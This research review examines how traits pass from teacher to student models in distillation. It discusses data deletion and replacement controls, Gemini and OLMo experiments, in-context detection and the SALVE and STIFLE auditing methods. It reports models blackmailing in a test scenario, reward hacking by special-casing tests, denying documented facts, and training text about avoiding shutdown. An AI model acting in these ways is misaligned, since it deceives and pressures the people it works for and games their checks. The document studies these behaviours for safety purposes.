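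Even when the two students' datasets are the same size, filtering leaves them with different prompts. This difference was probably minor in the paraphrase study, where the judge accepted 84.8% of the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of unrelated sentences and 87.2% of the neutral teacher's. It could be much larger for rollouts from a reward-hacking teacher, because the filter may remove nearly every response to the problems that are easiest to cheat on. In that case, the control student's data needs to be matched prompt by prompt, which the deletion study did not do.

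## Regenerated data: the same prompts answered by another source

Deleting a rollout removes both the teacher's response and the prompt it answered. In the deletion study by Dang and colleagues, the preference might therefore have come from the remaining responses or from the gaps in the prompt set. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by keeping every prompt and having another source write some or all of the responses.

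Replacement also works better than deletion when the training data is redundant. Suppose any 1,000 of a teacher's 10,000 rollouts are enough to teach a student some trait. If an experimenter deletes 5,000 of them, the student still learns the trait, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that those 5,000 were harmless. Deleting 9,500 removes the trait, but the student trains on only 500 examples and may memorize them. If another model answers those 9,500 prompts instead, the student still sees 10,000 examples.

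Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this argument in June 2026, when it proposed replacement as an alternative to training data attribution, which usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples. The team compared replacement to activation patching, in which researchers replace a model's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on another instead of setting it to zero. Replacing a response also changes the student more than deleting it does, because the student also learns from the new response. This makes effects easier to detect but harder to interpret.

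### Gemini trained on OLMo's prompts

Google DeepMind had already found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) rather than later reinforcement learning. To find out which part of the fine-tuning data was responsible, the team compared the training pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash, which has three unwanted traits, with the one for OLMo 3, which lacks them.

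The first trait is date confusion. When asked to summarize documents dated 2026, Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. The second is blackmail, in a modified version of Anthropic's email scenario. The third is negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and paired them with four sets of responses. One set was OLMo's original responses, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and tested the four students.

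If a trait appears no matter which teacher wrote the responses, it probably comes from pretraining, or the prompts leave the behavior open and the student falls back on its pretraining. If it appears only with Gemini's responses, something in those responses must be the cause. The result of this comparison was different for each trait.

**Date confusion** persisted when Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it trained on OLMo's data or on responses from Kimi or GLM. The students consistently showed less of it than their teachers. When the team randomly mixed Gemini's responses with OLMo's, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the mixture.

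**Blackmail** also depended on the teacher, but the students scored higher than their teachers. The random mixtures gave noisier results, and a smaller share of Gemini's responses seemed to be enough to produce the behavior. OLMo is a poor comparison because it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, probably for lack of ability. Flash trained on OLMo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but was the least likely to act on it. The responses therefore seem to have mainly affected whether Flash acted on the opportunity after noticing it.

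**Negative emotion** fell when Flash trained on OLMo's prompts instead of Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since Flash trained on OLMo's data still showed more negative emotion than OLMo did. The rest could come from frustrated responses that occur only on Gemini's own prompts, or from those prompts leaving unclear how the model should react to criticism. Having other models answer Gemini's prompts would help distinguish these two explanations, but the team has not tried it.

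The result for negative emotion may not generalize beyond these models. Conmy drew prompts from the same OLMo distribution and found that Gemma's responses made a Qwen student gloomier than Llama's did. So responses to these prompts can transmit gloom, at least when the teacher is gloomy enough and the student is receptive.

### Keep, switch or drop

To find which responses mattered, the team had a judge model pick out 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date, and 540 for which either response involved roleplay. The team then trained Flash on four versions of each subset. The table shows date confusion for the date subset and blackmail for the roleplay subset. Both followed the same pattern.

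| Responses in the subset | Responses to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's (keep) | OLMo's | Appears |
| None (drop) | OLMo's | Stays absent |
| OLMo's (switch) | Gemini's | Disappears |
| None (drop) | Gemini's | Remains |

Google DeepMind describes these subsets as "sufficient and necessary", but I think "necessary" is misleading. In the last row, the student never saw Gemini's responses to the date prompts and still became confused about dates, so the other 9,266 responses were enough to produce the trait.

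The last two rows differ only in whether the data includes OLMo's 734 responses to the date prompts. Those responses must therefore have suppressed a trait that the rest of the data would have produced. Switching from Gemini's responses to OLMo's is equivalent to dropping Gemini's and then adding OLMo's. Dropping Gemini's did almost nothing, so nearly all of the effect came from adding OLMo's. The experiment found a way to suppress the trait, but it did not identify what carries the trait in the other 9,266 responses.

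The first two rows provide better evidence about a carrier. Adding Gemini's responses to a particular 7% of the prompts was enough to produce date confusion. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data, so a random 7% of its responses should produce only a small part of the effect. If a hidden signal were spread evenly over everything Gemini writes, the effect would not depend on the subject of the prompts. The obvious explanation is that some of these responses openly doubted the date and the student learned from them.

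The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student which learns to play roles starts to blackmail too. This would be semantic inheritance, although few readers would think to remove roleplay to prevent blackmail. The explanation fits poorly with the last row, where blackmail persisted without any of the identified roleplay. The judge may have missed milder examples, or the tendency may also show in responses that aren't roleplay.

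The team tried three other subsets: all refusals (210 prompts), mentions of being in a simulation (2,327), and 89 prompts that either model had refused from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. None affected date confusion more than its size would predict, but almost all affected blackmail. Even using Gemini's responses for just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

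That last result is hard to explain by a faint hidden pattern, since students in the number experiments typically needed thousands of examples. From 89 responses, a student could more easily learn a visible lesson about which requests to refuse. But the blackmail results were noisy and there were many comparisons, so I would want to see this result repeated with several seeds before relying on it.

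### The argument against subliminal learning

Google DeepMind counts the transfer of date confusion and blackmail as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights. The one-step theorem assumes shared starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect transfer here. But Tang and colleagues showed with number lists that preferences can also pass between models with different starting weights, so this difference makes a hidden signal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

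The argument is also weaker for two Gemini models than for unrelated ones. Models from the same developer probably share much of their pretraining text, and the developer may have used one to train the other, so they may share accidental associations.

The only teacher that passed on both traits was also the only one from the student's family. Kimi and GLM are unrelated to Gemini, but the students they taught did not keep the traits, so those results don't show whether an unrelated teacher that has them would pass them on. Two further experiments would separate the effect of family from the effect of the teacher having the trait: training an unrelated student on Gemini's responses, and training Flash on the responses of an unrelated teacher that has the trait.

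The team also argues that students scored below their teachers on date confusion but above them on blackmail, whereas subliminal learning might be expected to make students simply copy their teachers' traits. I find this argument less convincing. Students in the number experiments rarely matched their teachers, and how much they picked up varied with the trait and with the student's receptiveness. A hidden signal could combine with Flash's pretrained tendencies just as visible content could.

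### The open replication

Conmy's Nemotron student learned to blackmail from the rollouts of Gemma, a model from an unrelated family, so the experiment provides one of the missing comparisons. Conmy also repeated the switching and dropping test on this student. Of the 20,000 prompts, 844 (4.2%) appeared to involve roleplay. For the switch, the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B answered these 844 prompts instead of Gemma. Qwen blackmailed in only 3 of 150 runs of the scenario.

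| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (Nemotron before distillation) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

Distillation from Gemma added 21.1 points to Nemotron's original rate. After the switch, only 4.0 of those points remained, a reduction of about 81%, even though Gemma had written 95.8% of the responses. Dropping the roleplay prompts made no difference.

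This replicates the puzzle in a student for which a hidden signal is a less likely explanation. It also means the pattern Google DeepMind found is probably not specific to Gemini. But the same ambiguity remains, because Qwen's 844 responses could have taught Nemotron to behave well in dramatic scenarios without removing whatever it had learned from Gemma. Having Qwen answer 844 random prompts instead would show how much of the improvement depends on roleplay.

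The censorship experiment shows the effect of adding responses more directly, because it removed no data. Conmy's Llama student denied about 35% of documented facts after training on 20,000 of Qwen's rollouts, almost none of which concerned sensitive Chinese topics. Conmy then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the data with responses from one of two teachers. The student's denial rate rose to 48% with Qwen's responses (Qwen's own rate was 44%) and fell to about 5% with responses from Gemma 3 27B, which answers these questions honestly.

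All 20,000 of Qwen's original rollouts were still in the data when the rate fell to 5%, so whatever had taught the student to deny facts was still there. About 660 honest responses, roughly 3% of the enlarged dataset, were enough to override it on the test questions. This is useful to a developer who knows which trait to look for, but it does little to explain how the student acquired the original 35% rate. The added prompts were also about China, like the test questions, so the student may have learned what to say about China while keeping a more general habit of siding with official accounts.

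The replacement teacher can also pass on traits of its own. Gemma was the honest teacher in this experiment, but it passed on despair in another. A developer who switches teachers to remove one trait needs to test the student for the new teacher's traits as well.

### Regenerating a single statistic

The replacement source can be a random sampler instead of a language model. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only how often each one appeared in the teacher's lists. These draws kept 40% to 92% of the transfer across four animals and three small Pythia models, so the frequencies alone must be enough to carry at least part of the preference.

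To make the synthetic lists, the researchers counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 lists. They then took lists from the original, unbiased model, kept the prompts and the length of each list, and replaced every number with a random draw at the teacher's frequencies. Each draw was independent of the prompt and of the other numbers.

They measured how much of the transfer survived by comparing three students. In Pythia-160M, a student trained on a dog-loving teacher's real lists gave "dog" an average probability of 0.730. A student trained on the synthetic lists gave it 0.459, and a control student trained on the original model's lists gave it 0.011. The share of transfer retained was therefore

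(0.459 − 0.011) / (0.730 − 0.011) = 62%

The researchers tested whether the particular numbers mattered by randomly reassigning the teacher's frequencies among numbers with equally many digits. This kept the lists just as repetitive but changed which numbers were common. Transfer fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons.

The shares retained probably overstate how much of the teacher's signal lies in the frequencies. The teachers usually stopped after one number, while the synthetic lists contained about ten, so students trained on the synthetic lists saw many more draws from the teacher's distribution. The researchers therefore also tested shorter synthetic lists. The table shows the share of transfer retained for the dog preference at two stages of the model's pretraining, with teacher and student from the same stage.

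| Numbers in each synthetic list | Step 125,000 | Step 143,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 29% |
| Three | 85% | 49% |
| About ten | 101% | 62% |

In the fairest comparison for the final model, which used a single number per list, the synthetic data retained 29% of the transfer instead of 62%. Number frequencies mattered even less for final-stage teachers that wrote longer lists. Even synthetic lists of about ten numbers retained only 11% of the transfer from these teachers on average, so most of their signal probably depended on which numbers followed which, or on how the numbers related to the prompt.

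Retention depended much more on the teacher's stage than on the student's. Averaged over students, it ranged from 28% to 129% across teacher stages, while for students from step 95,000 onward it ranged only from 76% to 92%. Students that learned well from real lists generally learned well from synthetic ones too.

The synthetic lists retained less of the transfer in OLMo. When the preference was for elephants, four models kept 5%, 27%, 28% and 36% of the transfer, and the lowest figure came from the model with the strongest transfer from real lists. These experiments also used a different animal and different training settings, so the gap may not be due to the model family. Longer training did not close the gap in the two cases the researchers checked.

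These results are an exception to the prediction that a non-semantic trait will vanish when another source writes the responses. A random number generator produced these lists, and the preference survived because the generator reproduced the statistic that carried it. A replacement model might reproduce such a statistic by accident, particularly if it shares the teacher's training data or imitates its style. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the new and old responses on simple measures such as word frequencies.

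The opposite experiment removes one statistic and keeps everything else. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did this with number lists from two Qwen teachers, one told to love ravens and the other snails. The raven teacher's numbers tended to be larger. Kim and Choi selected whole answers from each teacher so that the average first digit matched, which also removed the difference in how often the two teachers chose high and low numbers. Transfer, measured as the difference in preference between the two teachers' students, stayed at 104% of its original value. Selecting answers by an unrelated property left 83%, a difference well within the noise.

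So the students had learned from something other than the most obvious difference between the two datasets. Banning 14 features of the numbers (particular digits in particular positions) did cut transfer, to 26%, even though the teachers' character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount. Transfer more closely followed how much likelier one teacher was than the other to write each token. That measure fell to 53% under the ban but stayed at 98% when the average digits matched. Calculating it requires both teachers' probabilities, which someone with only the text doesn't have.

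Kim and Choi forced both teachers to write the same numbers, so the teachers could choose only details such as spacing, commas and when to stop. More than nine in ten answers were then identical character for character. Even with the numbers matched, the two teachers' students differed, but the effect was reversed: the raven teacher's students leaned toward snails.

### What a rewrite changes

When a different model answers the same prompts, at least three things change at once. The new responses may make different points, may differ in length and tone, and no longer carry the first teacher's hidden signal. If the student no longer picks up the trait, any of these changes could be the reason. Asking the second model to rewrite the original responses without changing their meaning is more informative, because the content stays roughly the same.

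In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a trait could survive even when another model paraphrased every response, which suggests that content preserved by the paraphrase can carry the trait. Gisler and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the biased teacher paraphrases someone else's content, and found gains of up to 19 points. Neither result alone shows how much meaning and wording each contribute to the same trait.

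An experiment could measure the effects of visible content and hidden signal separately by varying which model answers the prompts and which rewrites the answers. It would use the teacher and a clean model, which is a copy of the teacher from before it acquired the trait. Both models answer the same prompts, and then each rewrites both sets of responses without changing their meaning. All four resulting datasets have been rewritten once, so any disturbance from rewriting affects them all. The table gives made-up rates of the trait in four students, each trained on one of the datasets.

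| Whose meaning | Clean model's wording | Biased teacher's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model's | 5% | 12% |
| Biased teacher's | 30% | 40% |

In this example, the meaning of the biased teacher's answers alone adds 25 points, and their wording alone adds 7. Together they add 35, so 3 points appear only when both are present. A separate judge would have to check that the rewrites are faithful, because a clean model may correct the behavior it is supposed to preserve.

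Wording still includes both a visible tone and any hidden signal. The experimenter can separate them by training a second student, from a model family unrelated to the teacher's, on the same four datasets. A warm or deferential tone should affect both students, while a hidden signal that depends on the teacher's particular weights should mostly affect the related one. If the biased teacher's wording adds 7 points in the related student and 6 in the unrelated one, tone is the more likely explanation.

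The choice of rewriter can also affect how strongly a student learns a visible trait. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote responses that expressed concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit, and a Qwen3.5-4B student trained on the rewrites. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced stronger traits, but Qwen3.5-4B's rewrites reduced the student's accuracy less on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

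GPT-4.1's rewrites worked better even though Qwen was the model that shared weights with the student, so a hidden signal tied to shared weights can't explain the difference. GPT-4.1 may have stated the reasons more forcefully, or its less familiar text may have changed the student more. Follow-up tests suggest that unfamiliar text explains the loss of accuracy. Rewrites by Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, also reduced the student's accuracy, while rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own did.

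This creates a problem for the crossed experiment when teacher and student share their starting weights. The clean model is then the student itself before training, and a student may learn little from text it could have written. If the trait weakens after the clean model rewrites the teacher's responses, the cause could be the loss of the hidden signal or the student learning less from the visible content. Adding a second clean model from another family as a rewriter would help distinguish the two. If the trait weakens with the first model's rewrites but stays strong with the second's, the weakening probably came from the familiarity of the text rather than the loss of the signal, provided the second model didn't make the trait more explicit.

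An experimenter with access to the teacher's weights does not need a second writer. Kim and Choi identified a few internal components that seemed to carry the trait into the output, then had the biased teacher write its number lists again with those components' activity replaced by that of a neutral teacher. Transfer to the students fell by 46% (95% confidence interval 20% to 72%), while replacing the activity of randomly chosen components had no detectable effect. The new lists kept the format of the old ones. About half of the transfer remained, and the method has so far been tried only on number lists.

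## In-context exposure and other reading tests

Editing or regenerating data can accidentally disturb a hidden signal. An experimenter can avoid this by leaving the teacher's data unchanged and checking whether any reader can find the trait in it. In matched in-context exposure, the reader is the student's starting model. The experimenter puts some of the data in that model's prompt and asks the questions that would test a trained student, then compares the answers with those the same model gives when its prompt contains an equal amount of data from a neutral teacher.

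If a model shows the trait when given the data in its context, the data contains a cue that the model can pick up by reading. If only a student trained on the data shows the trait, a hidden pattern becomes more likely, though there are several more ordinary explanations.

### Setting up the comparison

The reader has to be the exact model the student starts from, because other models may not detect a hidden signal. The two teachers also need similar instructions and the same prompts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses control teachers whose system prompts follow the real teachers' template but don't specify the traits.

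The format also matters, as Nief and colleagues showed with system prompts. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little of their teacher's preference until the test questions also asked for reasoning. A model that reads the data in its prompt may be just as sensitive to how a question is asked.

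Varying the number of examples is useful because a model's behavior can change abruptly as more are added. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. The model identified as Hitler half the time with about six facts in the prompt, and almost always with 15. An experimenter who tried only two or three might have concluded that the facts had no effect.

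Answer probabilities can reveal shifts that sampled answers miss. If the probability of "owl" rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, a hundred sampled answers will probably contain no owls either way. Sampled answers can also fail to follow the requested format. A model that has just read 500 lists of numbers may well reply with another number. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave a valid one-word answer only about half the time, against 99% for the control students.

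Morgulis and Hewitt count a bias as transferred to a trained student only if the student gives the biased answer a higher probability than both the original model and a neutral teacher's student do. The same standard would suit in-context exposure. The experimenter should also record the probabilities of related answers, since a cue might raise the probability of "hawk" when the teacher was biased toward eagles.

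This test has produced little evidence. The main result still comes from Cloud and colleagues, whose models could not identify the trait even with hundreds or thousands of examples in their prompts, as Hadley and Gultepe recount. Later papers tend to cite that result rather than repeat the experiment. Identifying a trait is also harder than starting to show it, so a model could fail to name owls as the hidden subject while becoming slightly more likely to call them its favorite animal.

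### What a model can miss in its prompt

A prompt holds far fewer examples than a training run, which matters a lot when each example carries only a faint cue. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from those written by a neutral one. It scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable.

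That is true of single lists, but not necessarily of the whole dataset. If the classifier's scores for both kinds of list follow bell curves of the same width, a result of 0.53 means that their means are about 0.106 standard deviations apart. Averaging over n independent lists shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the gap becomes 0.106√n standard errors. The 0.53 could be a fluke, but if the cue is real, the gap would be 1.5 standard errors for 200 lists in a prompt, which is easy to mistake for chance, and 10.6 for the 10,000 lists in the training data, which is too large to mistake for chance.

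A model can also fail to use a meaningful cue in its prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The trained model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. Anyone with a map could work out the city from the distances, so the cue is semantic. When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the relevant examples in the prompt, it essentially failed.

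Quantity may not be the main reason, because going from 10 examples to 200 brought little or no improvement. The researchers didn't let the model reason about the examples before answering, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests. Berczi and colleagues also found that putting up to 90 examples in the prompt had essentially no effect, using three datasets from a study of fine-tuning, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. So when a trait appears in training but not in context, a person may still be able to find its cause.

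As with students from another family, the experimenter should first check that the model responds to data that shows the trait openly. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that a prompt containing bad examples on one narrow subject can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. With 16 examples, the rate of misbehavior ranged from 1% to 24% depending on the model and the subject. At the low end, the effect of even a blatant cue would be hard to detect.

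A positive result is also hard to interpret, because a model that reads ten programs with special-cased tests may write an eleventh simply by continuing the pattern. Afonin and colleagues attribute the misbehavior they observed to a conflict between safety and following the context, and they found that telling models to put the context first made the misbehavior worse.

A model that can use information in its prompt may also still fail to learn it from training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash statements about fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description. When asked to identify a celebrity from the description, the model was nearly perfect with the data in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning on it. A trait that appears in context therefore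 shows that the data contains a readable cue, but not that a student trained on the data would learn from it.

### Reading numbers with the student's own model

If a teacher differs from the student's starting model only in its system prompt, one can in principle recover that prompt from the teacher's data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves this for unlimited, unfiltered data. When the starting model is given a candidate prompt, its loss on the teacher's data is a constant plus a measure of how far its predictions are from the teacher's. That measure is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt.

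The hard part is finding the prompt. The paper's method, SALVE, freezes the model, replaces its system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, and tunes those vectors until the model predicts the data well. SALVE then asks the model to state its system prompt in words. The first attempt is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the candidates that best predict the data.

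The researchers tried this on number lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. For each prompt, the table shows how well it predicts the lists (lower loss is better) and how often an untrained model given that prompt names the teacher's animal.

| System prompt | Loss on the number lists | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
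| Gibberish found by another search method (GBDA) | 0.452 | 9% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 9% |

SALVE's prompts mentioned the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini's prompts never mentioned it in 20 runs, even though the model saw examples of the data and the scores of earlier proposals. One of its prompts described "a strict numeric puzzle solver". The student's own model could therefore recover the trait from lists in which an outside reader found no sign of it.

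However, SALVE needed gradients to do this, so it is a hybrid of reading and training. The gibberish prompts closed 60% of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the teacher's, but barely changed the model's favorite animal. Evidently, a prompt can capture much of the pattern in the numbers without mentioning cats.

When a student fails to inherit a trait, the signal may still be in the data. SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had almost no effect on students. Two Llama models barely picked up their teachers' preferences under the usual setup, but they did pick them up once the researchers added 16 arbitrary tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing.

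The method can work across model families with a different carrier. The researchers used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset, choosing those that best agreed with a prompt about an evil AI. They then ran SALVE on the OLMo model and on unrelated models. One prompt recovered with Qwen described an entity whose sole purpose was to spread misery, while randomly selected pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

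Another approach reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. To predict what training on a dataset would do, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages the activity the dataset produces in the untrained model, then adds this average while the model answers test questions. An average can cover any number of examples, so prompt length is no longer a limit. But the method may not help with number lists. Hadley and Gultepe compared the average activity on 512 lists from steered teachers with the average on 512 neutral lists and found no trace of the animal.

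Hadley and Gultepe had more success with the gradients for predicting the lists. For steered teachers, the gradients pointed partly toward the teacher's steering vector, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. They found nothing in the gradients for prompted teachers. Even in the successful cases, they doubt that they could have recognized the trait without already knowing the right vectors.

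### The topic left behind in filtered prose

Ordinary prose is much easier to read in bulk. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied filtered phantom-transfer datasets, each biased toward one of the five targets that Draganov and colleagues used, such as Catholicism or Stalin. They looked for each dataset's target topic with a small text-embedding model, which converts passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

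They embedded each of the teacher's answers, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. This average represents how the teacher's answers differ from normal ones. They compared it with 780 terms from Wikidata, a public database of concepts, and took the 20 closest. They counted a topic as found if any of those 20 terms matched a keyword listed for that topic.

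When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the method found the true topic for 97% of datasets and flagged each incorrect topic 7% of the time, for a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.83 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). When the teacher was unknown and the clean answers came from two other models, the rates were 57% and 11%, and the coefficient fell to 0.46. Every model has its own style, and only a copy of the teacher can cancel out the teacher's style.

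Each dataset had one true topic out of five possible ones, so at these rates about 78% of flags were correct when the teacher was known and 56% when it was not. At the same rates, an auditor who doesn't know the teacher and screens for 100 topics would get about 11 false alarms per dataset.

The signature comes from a slight shift in vocabulary across thousands of answers, not from answers that mention the topic, because the filters had already used most of the keywords to clean the data. The shift depends on the teacher. For the United Kingdom, the words closest to Gemma's signature included "Antiques" and "Pub", while GPT-4.1's included "telly" and "bloke". So the subject can still be identified from the whole collection even when each answer passes the filter.

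The method often finds only the target's general category. It confused Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom. It detects a subject but not an attitude, so a dataset that attacks Catholicism might look like one that praises it. It was also tested only on datasets that were biased throughout and toward a single target. Most importantly for the question of cause, nobody has removed the shift in vocabulary and trained a student on what remains, so the shift may only accompany whatever carries the preference.

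The same may not hold for number lists, since Shah and colleagues found that natural-language and number carriers behave differently.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Jürß and Liò could search for unknown topics, but only among the terms in their vocabulary. Egan and colleagues tried to discover an inherited trait without a list of candidates, by examining what several students of one teacher have in common.

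The teacher generates datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the same starting model is trained on each one. Some of the changes in each copy's weights are specific to its task. If the teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes, the part of the change due to the trait should be about the same in every copy. The method, called STIFLE, therefore looks for a direction in the weights along which all the copies moved by similar amounts.

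In a simplified, made-up example, three students move 0.95, 1.1 and 0.95 units along the trait's direction, and 2, 4 and 6 units along a direction for some skill. The average change is larger for the skill, at 4 units against 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1 / 0.005 = 200 for the trait and 4 / 2.67 = 1.5 for the skill, so the trait now has the larger value. STIFLE makes the same adjustment for all directions at once by multiplying the average change by the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances.

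Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen students with animal preferences, using ten tasks that ranged from number lists to news summaries. For each student, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from that student's weight change. On the tasks where they measured performance, subtracting the direction at the right strength removed the preference and left performance almost intact.

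To find out what the direction meant, the researchers subtracted it roughly five to eight times over. The students then began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as questions about capital cities, so a reader could identify the trait without having suspected it. Oddly, this didn't turn the preference into a dislike. The animal came up whether the question was about favorites, least favorites or neither. Subtracting the direction more than about eight times over made the output incoherent.

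STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait. The most consistent change might be a habit of writing short answers, which the deletion study's teachers passed on to all their students. The experiments covered only one model and one kind of trait, and the same system prompt produced the trait in every task. A teacher that misbehaves only in certain situations might not produce a consistent change.

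The method also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. That is reasonable for a love of owls, but special-casing a test helps a program pass it, so reward hacking might look like a coding skill. Because STIFLE examines weights instead of text, it would detect a trait that came from readable remarks just as well as one that came from a hidden pattern. An auditor can use it to learn which trait to look for, but still needs the other controls to find out how the student acquired it.

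## Reward hacking and sycophancy: the direct tests

Much of what researchers know about hidden signals comes from experiments on animal preferences, which they can install with one sentence and measure with one question. Only a few studies have used a teacher that reward-hacks or flatters, and their designs are very different. One trained students on ordinary code and reasoning, and another trained them only on numbers.

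### Honest programs, suspicious reasoning

The coding study by Azarbal and colleagues is the closest to something a developer might do by accident. When the prompt allowed GPT-4o-mini to special-case incorrect tests, a judge model classed 28% of its programs as hacks. To build the training set, the researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and kept one honest response at random, if there was one. They then searched the remaining responses for words such as "incorrect" and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed, which left 146 responses.

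They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these rollouts with the encouraging prompt still in place, and another copy without it. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the prompt hacked less than the original model, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though every program it had learned from was honest.

Azarbal and colleagues added that this copy hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks. A commenter called the comparison misleading, because the hacks-only model was trained with the prompt in place and might have learned to hack only when told to. The objection seems right, since a model trained on hacks without the prompt hacked the most.

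The most likely cause is in the reasoning before each program. According to a judge model, only 50% of the rollouts mentioned test cases, 32% (about 47 rollouts) stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was incorrect. In one rollout, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning mentioned "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but the program was correct. In another, the stated plan was to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the program returned the largest.

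A commenter suggested why such reasoning could affect the model more than 146 honest programs. GPT-4o-mini probably had strong tendencies in its final answers and much weaker ones in its reasoning, so training changed the reasoning more. Since the model tends to keep its answers consistent with its reasoning, it then hacked more often. On this explanation, the model would have inherited the hacking semantically, through sentences that a reader could find.

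### Testing other OpenAI models

To check for a hidden signal, Azarbal and colleagues trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's rollouts. Training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which both hacked a lot before training. All three models hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it. The researchers concluded that the effect was "not purely subliminal", though a hidden signal might have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

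The conclusion is probably correct, but the evidence from the two GPT-4.1 models is weaker than it looks. Training a model to write honest code while its prompt asks for hacks teaches it to ignore that request. The gap between the two training methods could therefore come from the prompt's effect on training rather than from anything the rollouts transmitted.

As a made-up example, suppose a model hacks 60% of the time before training, 30% after training with the prompt and 45% after training without it. If training on honest rollouts from an unprompted teacher also lowered the rate to 45%, the model would have inherited nothing from the prompted teacher. Azarbal and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on an unprompted teacher's rollouts, so the increase in GPT-4o is the best evidence that the rollouts passed something to another model.

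All four models also come from one developer, so they may share accidental associations, as the two Gemini models may. Some may even share starting weights. A student from the Llama or Qwen family would have made a better test, though transfer between families can't fully rule out a hidden pattern either.

Results from only 146 examples can vary a lot between runs, and when a commenter asked how many runs and seeds there had been, the reply didn't give a number. But students in the number experiments usually needed thousands of examples to learn a hidden signal from sampled text. These rollouts are longer than number lists, but 146 of them still seem more likely to teach a visible habit of reasoning than a faint statistical signal.

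### What the commenters wanted to see

Several commenters asked for an ablation that deletes the reasoning and trains the student on the programs alone. If the student still hacked more, the statements about passing tests could not be necessary for the effect. Two commenters guessed that most or all of the effect would disappear. Azarbal agreed that the experiment would be valuable, but the study doesn't include it.

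Even that test would need a control, because a student trained on programs without reasoning also learns to skip its own reasoning. The experimenter could delete the reasoning from an unprompted teacher's rollouts too, train a second student on them, and compare the two students. Rewriting the reasoning to omit any mention of tests would change the format less than deleting it.

Another commenter thought the filter itself might push the student toward hacking. The filter removes hacks on problems where hacking comes naturally, so the remaining problems may be hard to hack, and the most hack-like responses to them may only talk about hacking. The commenter gave an 80% chance that keeping the same set of problems would at least halve the effect in the other models.

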